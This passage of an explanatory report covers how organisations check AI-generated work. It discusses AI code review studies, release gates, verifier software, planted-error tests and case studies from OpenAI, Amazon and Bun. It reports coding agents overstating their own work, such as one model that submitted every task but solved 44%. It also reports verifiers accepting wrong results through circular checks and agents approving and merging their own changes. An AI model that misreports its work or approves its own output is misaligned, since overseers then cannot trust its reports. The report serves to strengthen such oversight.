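Some organisations send the reviewer's comments straight back to the coding agent. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested this with GitHub Copilot's code review. Two Claude models tried to repair pull requests with planted defects, most of which broke rules specific to the project. A run counted as a repair only if the defect was gone and the new feature's files were still in place.

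The smaller model, Haiku 4.5, repaired the defects in 28% of runs when it reviewed the change on its own and in 40% when it had Copilot's comments. Sonnet 5.5 repaired them in 47% of runs on its own and in 46% with the comments. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful gain for Haiku.

On pull requests without a defect, both models edited sound code in 12 of 15 runs after Copilot's review. Without the review, Haiku did so in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Copilot's comments prompted edits, but the models already tended to change something when asked to look for problems.

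Wynter's company sells a rival checker, which did far better in the same study. That checker had been given each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Copilot ran on default settings with no custom rules, and the agent had only one session to act on Copilot's comments, compared with up to two for the rival's. The comparison mainly shows how much a reviewer gains from knowing the rules, and a team that wrote them into Copilot's instructions might get better results.

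A list of faults can make whoever receives it stop looking for others. When one defect broke four calls to a function, the rival checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku then repaired only that call, although without the checker it had repaired all four every time.

### Combining a model with a person

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would find 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source part of CRBugBench. People had already caught half of the bugs, and the model found 64.2% of the rest. That is a strong reason to add a model, because the original process had missed all of those bugs. The model also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, which is a reason to keep the people.

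People and models seem to notice different things. People did relatively better on problems that would make code hard to maintain, and models did relatively better on severe bugs and those affecting reliability. These comparisons are based on the bugs reviewers happened to mention before merging, so they describe those projects' past reviews and don't test people and models on equal terms. In the broker's case, Okafor is more likely to know that a client is recently bereaved and needs a gentler letter, while a model can compare every date in a 60-page file.

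The 82.1% figure depends on people still catching the same bugs with the model's comments in front of them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received a model's review shifted their attention and found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

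It is therefore safer for the person to judge first, as with a second human verifier. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders directly for code or letters, so this advice rests on that experiment and the evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. On GitHub, the AI probably reviews first in most cases. Where Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could measure the delay, the median first AI review arrived within five minutes of the pull request, before most colleagues would have opened it. A team that wants an independent human judgement has to hide the AI's comments until the person has recorded a verdict.

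For the broker's letters, the procedure could be:

1. Okafor checks the letter against the client file and records a verdict.
2. If Okafor accepts it, a model from a different developer than the drafting model's gets the letter and the client file. It doesn't see Okafor's verdict or the drafting model's notes.
3. The model lists specific doubts, most serious first, each with the passage in the file that supports it.
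4. The mailing system holds any letter with a doubt about the name, amount, deadline or an unanswered request.
5. Okafor looks up the passage and records a final verdict.

Whether this pays depends on how often the model misses the same errors as Okafor. Each week, Okafor accepts about 912 letters, 10 of them wrong. Suppose the model performs as Opus did on the patches at high effort, catching 55% of wrong letters and querying 6% of correct ones. It will query about 54 correct letters, and rechecking them at €4 each costs €216. If its mistakes are unrelated to Okafor's, it catches five or six of the 10 wrong letters and saves about €1,100. If it catches only two, because it tends to miss the same errors as Okafor, it saves €400, which still covers the rechecking. If it catches just one, the review costs slightly more than it saves.

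If the model replaced Okafor, it would let through about 23 of the 50 wrong letters each week at the same rates, compared with Okafor's 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports leaving people out only for narrow changes with minor consequences. The broker might accept a model as the named verifier for summaries of routine internal meetings, where mistakes are easy to correct. The register should then list the model's exact version, the evidence it receives and the doubts that stop release.

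## Enforcing the assignments and measuring what they miss

The register may name Okafor as the verifier of client letters while the mailing system sends whatever a claims handler puts in its queue, checked or not. An assignment works only if the software that releases the output enforces it. Even then, the broker doesn't know how good the check is until it measures how many errors Okafor misses.

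### Rules that make an assignment hold

Five rules block the most common ways of bypassing a check. The table shows how they apply to a code change on GitHub and to a payment at the broker.

| Rule | Code change on GitHub | Payment at the broker |
|---|---|---|
| The producer cannot approve | Approval by the author, or by whoever asked Copilot for the change, doesn't count | The payment system refuses approval from the clerk who ran the invoice-reading model |
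| No verdict, no release | Nobody can merge until the required reviewers approve and the required tests pass | Nothing goes to the bank until L. Moreau accepts the payment |
| A change cancels the approval | New commits dismiss earlier approvals | A new payee, account or amount resets the payment to "not verified" |
| An absent verifier has a deputy | Any member of the responsible team can approve | K. Adeyemi steps in; if both are away, the payment waits |
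| A check that did not run is "not verified" | The merge waits for a required test that hasn't reported | The payment waits if the contract database is offline |

Release has to depend on the verifier's verdict because a producer's claim to have finished is poor evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. It recommends that an agent's own report move a job no further than "ready for checking".

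Some outputs will have to be sent without the normal check, for example when a court deadline falls during a system failure. The broker should name the person who can allow this and have the system record the reason. If every administrator can quietly skip the check, they will do so whenever the queue is long.

### GitHub's rules for changes written by agents

A team on GitHub can set conditions that a pull request must meet before anyone merges it into the main code. These can include a number of approvals, passing tests, and approval by a *code owner*, a person or team listed in a project file as responsible for certain parts of the code. If the file lists a team, any member can approve when another is away. Administrators may be able to bypass the conditions unless the project's settings prevent it.

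Agents complicate the rule against approving one's own work. When Copilot writes a change, the pull request comes from Copilot's account, so barring authors from approving their own pull requests wouldn't stop the developer who gave the instructions from approving it. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve. GitHub therefore treats the developer as one of the change's producers. A team that runs another supplier's agent under a separate account should test whether the same restriction applies.

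The other reviewer no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval. Before relying on it, a team should use a test project to check whether GitHub allows a merge when Copilot approves a change it wrote at a developer's request. If so, Copilot could be checking its own work where the team meant to have a separate reviewer. Requiring a human code owner's approval as well would avoid this.

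Even with the feature off, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count as an approval, but a colleague may read it before forming an opinion.

By default, a person must approve GitHub's automated workflows, including tests, before they run on Copilot's changes, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators turn this step off so that tests start at once. Either setting can be reasonable, but a change whose tests are still waiting for approval is "not verified".

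A skipped test can be harder to notice. GitHub has traditionally reported success for a job that is skipped because of a condition in its settings. But if a whole workflow doesn't start because of which files changed, its check stays pending and blocks the merge. A team can find out how its project behaves by skipping each required test on purpose and trying to merge.

### The same rules for a payment

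Suppose D. Reyes, an accounts clerk, has the model read a supplier's invoice and prepare a payment of €18,400. The payment system calculates a *fingerprint* of the instruction, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Moreau compares the payee, account and amount with the contract and the invoice, and accepts the payment. The system stores this verdict with the fingerprint.

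Just before sending the payment, the system calculates the fingerprint again. If Reyes has changed the account number in the meantime, the two fingerprints differ and the payment goes back to Moreau. Late changes to bank details are worth rechecking because fraudsters often pose as a supplier with a new account.

The payment's second verifier needs a separate deputy, because Adeyemi can't stand in for both verifiers on the same payment. Waiting for an absent verifier may cost the broker a late fee. If payments often have to wait, the broker needs more deputies, or staff will start looking for ways around the hold.

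### What to record

A verdict record should let someone who wasn't there establish what the verifier checked and whether that version went out. For the payment, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and version | Payment 4471, version 2, with its fingerprint |
| Producer | Invoice model, version 3.2; D. Reyes |
| Verifier | L. Moreau, as named in the register |
| Points to check | Payee, account, amount |
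| Evidence | Signed contract of 12 March; invoice 208 |
| Automated checks | Duplicate search, version 5, completed at 10:01 |
| Verdict and reason | Rejected: account differs from the contract |
| Times | Opened 10:02, decided 10:09 |
| Override | None |
| Release | Not sent |

Version numbers matter for automated checks as well as for outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties each verdict to the version of the output, the version of the verifier and the environment in which the check ran. A pass against last year's price list doesn't show that this year's premiums are correct. The paper also gives a corrected output a new identity instead of changing an output that already has a verdict. If Reyes fixes the account number, version 3 gets its own record, and the broker can still count the rejection of version 2.

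Recorded reasons for closing a review comment are useful later if developers choose them from a short list. GitHub (2026) now lets developers close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". The share marked "Incorrect" gives a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites such a figure for Anthropic's review tool, whose findings the company's engineers marked as incorrect less than 1% of the time. This figure doesn't help to estimate how many bugs the tool missed, because engineers can only mark the comments it made.

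Software should write the record when the verifier gives a verdict, and the producer should not be able to edit it. Recording the times is also a form of staff monitoring, so the broker should tell its verifiers what it records and how it will use that information.

### Software that computes the verdict

Models can help with checking without having the power to accept an output. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system of this kind to check the finished work of AI agents. Six model roles do the parts that need judgement, and fixed software turns their findings into a verdict:

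1. An extractor breaks the agent's work into separate claims before any check runs, so the results can't influence which claims it lists.
2. A compiler writes the requirements for the final result. It sees the task and some information about the files as they were beforehand, but not the agent's account of its work. The agent therefore can't reduce the goal to passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for a wrong result that would meet the requirements, or a correct one that would fail them. If its objection still stands after the last round of repairs, the claim stays unverified.
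4. For each requirement, an "oracle" proposes a way to check it, an executor runs the check, and a judge reviews whether the check was adequate and ran as described.
5. The software applies these fixed rules to the final result:

| Findings on the final requirements | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A conclusive check finds that a mandatory requirement is not met | Refuted |
| A check or its review crashes or fails | Unverified |
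| Some checks can't run in the saved environment, and the rest pass | Partial |
| All pass, but only on the record of the agent's actions | Unverified |
| All pass, but some of the evidence is limited | Supported |
| All pass on conclusive evidence, including the delivered files | Verified |

If an agent revises a claim during its work, the software marks that claim and every claim that depends on it as stale. This applies the rule about changes after approval to each step of an argument.

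Sun and colleagues tested the system on recorded attempts at the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with five attempts for each task. The choice of attempt mattered for only 36 tasks, which had both passing and failing attempts. The system ranked a passing attempt at the top for 30 of them. An earlier method that gives each attempt a score did so for 24 with the same model, and for about 28 in its best published set-up with a different model. The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because a task counted as a success if a passing attempt was among those ranked top, and a handful of verdict levels can produce ties that a user would still have to break.

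In two of the six failures, the system verified a wrong attempt by comparing it with something the agent itself had produced. In two others, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

One wrong acceptance came from a task to find the fifth most similar document to a query. The verifier checked the agent's answer against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. With a stronger model in every role, the system returned "partial" instead of marking the ranking as confirmed, but it accepted another wrong result through the same kind of circular check. Fixed software prevents a model from recording a pass when a check has failed or never ran, but it can't ensure that the models chose the right check.

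When the system gave an agent feedback as it worked, the agent solved 73 of 87 TerminalBench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 computer security tasks instead of 37. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per arrangement. On TerminalBench, the system also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate, so extra effort may explain some of the gain. The work took roughly ten times as long.

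The evidence a verifier saves can be more useful than its verdict. One agent wrote a program for a matrix calculation that passed the benchmark's official tests. Those tests used only one matrix of each size, because they reset the random seed every time. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices, found one for which the program gave a wrong answer, and stored it. Anyone who doubts the rejection can run the program on that matrix.

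The broker doesn't need six models to apply the principle. A model may suggest what to compare, but a script should set a letter's status to "not verified" unless every required comparison has returned a match.

### A failed check that only a person can override

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A valid proof can't show that a theorem matches the original formula, so the project checks the match separately.

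Every theorem starts as "unverified". One model compares it with the source. Another translates the Lean version back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and a judge compares the translation with the source. Where possible, a program then calculates both sides of the formula at sample points. Another program tests whether the proof would work for any conclusion. If it would, the theorem's assumptions usually contradict each other.

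A theorem that fails a check stays unverified. Agents may repair it, but the repaired version has to go through the checks again. Only a human expert can mark a theorem as verified despite a failed check, for instance because the reference work contains a misprint.

The calculations can expose mistakes that careful comparison can't. In one set of problems, the source included the claim that a certain error never exceeds *C*|*z*|² for some fixed number *C*. For the function *e*ᶻ the error is |*z*|, so *C* would have to be at least 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The Lean version translated this false claim accurately and every model judge accepted it, so only the calculation revealed the mistake.

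Mei and Douglas tested their checks on three sets of statements whose correctness was already on record. One set, from their own project, included deliberate errors modelled on mistakes that had occurred earlier. They report the share of accepted statements that were wrong. Their counts also give the false acceptance and false rejection rates:

| Statements | Method | Wrong ones accepted | Correct ones rejected |
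|---|---|---|---|
| Project's own set | Combined checks | 5 of 289 (1.7%) | 45.1% |
| Project's own set | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 289 (9.7%) | 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | Combined checks | 3 of 106 (2.8%) | 38.4% |
| Graduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 106 (9.4%) | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | Combined checks | 14 of 204 (6.9%) | 14.7% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 8.0% |

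The 1.7% is probably optimistic for new work, because Mei and Douglas developed the checks on the same project. The false rejection rates look worse than they are. On the graduate set, experts reviewed the roughly 94 rejected statements labelled "correct" and judged only 35 to be false alarms. Most of the others had real defects.

The strictness still creates work for people. Of the 1,326 formulas the project had translated, 641 were verified, and at least 501 had a complete proof but were still unverified. An organisation under pressure to publish might well count those proofs as verification.

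The project is less strict about checks that can't run. Statements that can't be checked numerically, such as those involving infinite sums, can become verified without that check. Each theorem has a tag showing how it was checked, so readers can tell which ones went without the numerical check. The broker would need a similar tag if it let a letter pass without one of its usual comparisons.

### OpenAI: agents review agents

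Companies differ widely on who may approve AI-assisted work. *Harness engineering*, by OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026), describes a team with one of the most permissive approaches. The team built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which produced about a million lines of code and some 1,500 merged pull requests.

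The main verifiers are other Codex agents. The agent that writes a change reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until all the reviewers are satisfied. People may review a change but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. Automated rules block some faults, such as code in one part of the program that depends on a part it shouldn't. Few other checks can stop a merge, and the team often handles unreliable tests by rerunning them later.

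There is little evidence on outcomes. Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that building it took about a tenth as long as writing it by hand would have, but he gives no defect rate. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, until they had agents do this as well.

Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can review, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". High volume does make waiting a problem, but how easily an error can be corrected depends on what it did before anyone noticed it. A fault in an internal tool may annoy a colleague for an hour. The broker's letters also come in large volumes, but a client can lose a claim over a missed deadline.

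### Amazon: conflicting accounts of senior sign-off

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

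Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval.

Other reports suggest Amazon did tighten its checks. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to get two reviews before a change goes live. A rule that covers every change to those systems isn't specific to AI, so these reports and Amazon's denial could both be true.

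Accounts therefore differ on whether the verifier is a senior engineer or two reviewers, and Amazon denies any new requirement tied to AI. Nobody has published figures on whether incidents fell afterwards. If Amazon's explanation is right, a rule about AI-written code would have missed the incident, because the engineer relied on advice. As with the drug maker Purolea, the register needs a row for advice that people act on, and the verifier for that row has to check how old the source is.

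The Financial Times linked a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud division to the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, so an engineer could ask the colleague most likely to agree.

### Bun: old tests for new code

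Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner wrote rules for the translation and first tried them on three files, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a commentary that favours the project. Then 64 Claude agents translated the rest in about two days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that every change went through two model reviews meant to find faults.

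After all those reviews, the new program did not compile. The agents had not been allowed to run the compiler because it would have slowed them down, so their reviewers were judging code that had never been compiled. The compiler then reported about 1,600 errors, which Claude fixed in about 12 hours. The compiler can also reject several kinds of memory error that had caused bugs in the old version, at least in safe Rust.

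Bun's test suite was the strongest verifier. Its tests are in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions. Because they predate the translation, the agents' misunderstandings couldn't have shaped them. Few organisations have such a suite for the work they want to hand to a model.

There is some evidence from actual use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Willison noted that in July 2026 the new version was still only in Bun's early-release channel. Millions of users would soon notice frequent crashes, but they might take much longer to notice a rare wrong result, and a count of devices can't establish how many such faults remain.

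### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a verifier is to place *seeded errors* among the normal work and count how many the verifier misses. A random sample of ordinary letters is much less efficient. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

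Suppose the broker plants 60 wrong letters and the verifiers catch them all. If their true miss rate for such errors were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The broker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate for these errors is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. With one miss, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%, and with three, to about 12.4%.

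If the verifiers miss 12 of the 60, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a range of roughly 12% to 32%. The broker can use this figure in the break-even rule instead of a guess.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. The broker could collect letters that clients complained about and copy their faults into new drafts, as Mei and Douglas did with past translation errors. The broker should include omissions, such as an unanswered question, as well as wrong amounts. If all 60 planted errors are obvious, catching them all mainly shows that the verifiers can spot obvious errors. Even realistic planted errors can't represent a kind of error that nobody at the broker has noticed yet.

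The procedure could be:

1. The head of compliance prepares the wrong letters and keeps the list, which the verifiers can't see.
2. The system adds five a week to the normal 1,000. This raises the share of wrong letters only from 5% to about 5.5%, so the verifiers work under nearly normal conditions.
3. The mailing system blocks every planted letter, whatever the verdict, and records whether the verifier accepted it.
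4. After 12 weeks, the broker calculates the miss rate for the whole team and looks at which kinds of error got through.

The verifiers should know that the broker plants errors, but not when. With five verifiers, each sees about 12 letters with planted errors. Someone who catches all 12 could still be missing as many as 22% of such errors, so the results are too weak for ranking staff or setting bonuses.

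The same test works for scripts and models, where the broker can run hundreds of planted errors at once in a test environment. The broker should repeat the test when the drafting model changes, because a new model may make different mistakes.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

Planted errors measure how well the verifier catches mistakes. To estimate how many real errors remain in a batch of letters, the broker can have two people check the same letters separately and compare what they found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging some fish and counting the tagged ones in a later catch.

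Suppose Okafor finds 30 errors, Lind finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. Lind found 18 of Okafor's 30, or 60%. If Lind finds 60% of all errors, the 24 that Lind found point to a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each person found and *m* is the number both found. Together, Okafor and Lind found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain. The margin is wide for such small numbers. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to about 45, which means up to nine missed errors.

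The estimate is too low if the two people share blind spots. Suppose the letters contain another 10 errors that neither can see, because the client files give the wrong deadline. Okafor and Lind would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, and the estimate would still be 40. But the true total would be 50, with 14 errors missed instead of four. If two models with shared errors did the checking, the estimate would understate the missed errors even more.

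The estimate is too high if the two people look for different things. If Okafor concentrates on amounts and Lind on unanswered questions, they might find only nine of the same errors, and the formula would give a total of 80. Both should therefore work from the same checklist.

Counting doubtful findings as errors also distorts the result. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 different places, 93.4% of which were each flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as an argument for using different tools. But a flagged place isn't a confirmed bug, false alarms seldom coincide, and the same tool might flag different places if it ran twice. Yang and colleagues, who counted only known bugs, found no such benefit from using different models. The broker should confirm each finding before applying the formula.

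At a 5% error rate, about 800 letters contain 40 errors. Checking all 800 a second time costs around €3,200, which is too much to spend every week but affordable once or twice a year.

### Signs of a check in name only

Between these measurements, the verdict records can point to trouble. None of the signs below proves that a verifier has stopped checking.

| Sign | What it may also mean | What to do |
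|---|---|---|
| Approval takes less time than reading | The verifier had read an earlier version, or only one line changed | Compare the time with the amount of new text; reduce the number of letters per person |
| Almost no rejections | The letters are good, or the verifier corrects errors without recording them | Plant errors; make the system record each correction as a rejection |
| Clients or colleagues find errors | A few errors pass any check, the fault lay outside the assignment, or someone changed the letter after approval | Compare the fingerprints, then add the missing point to the assignment |
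| "Not verified" never appears | The evidence was always available | Withhold a document in a test and see which verdict the verifier gives |

At 240 words a minute, a 400-word letter takes 100 seconds to read, not counting any time spent in the client file. If Okafor approves most letters in 40 seconds, the broker should ask why. A minimum time would not help much, because a busy verifier can leave the letter open and do something else.

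Long review times don't prove that reviewers were careful either, since part of the time may be waiting. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, on teams that moved from little to heavy use of AI. Their median review time rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

The broker can compare its weekly count of rejections with the 88 that its earlier figures imply. Even if a better model leaves only 10 wrong letters in 1,000, there should still be about 57 rejections, most of them false alarms. Three rejections in a week would need an explanation, which planted errors can help to find.

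If the verifiers catch the planted errors, the letters are probably good, and the broker can consider checking fewer of them. If the verifiers miss many and approve quickly, they probably have too many letters, so the broker should assign more people or send fewer letters to each. If they take enough time and still miss many, more time is unlikely to help. They may need the client file open beside the letter, or a script for the comparisons that people get wrong.
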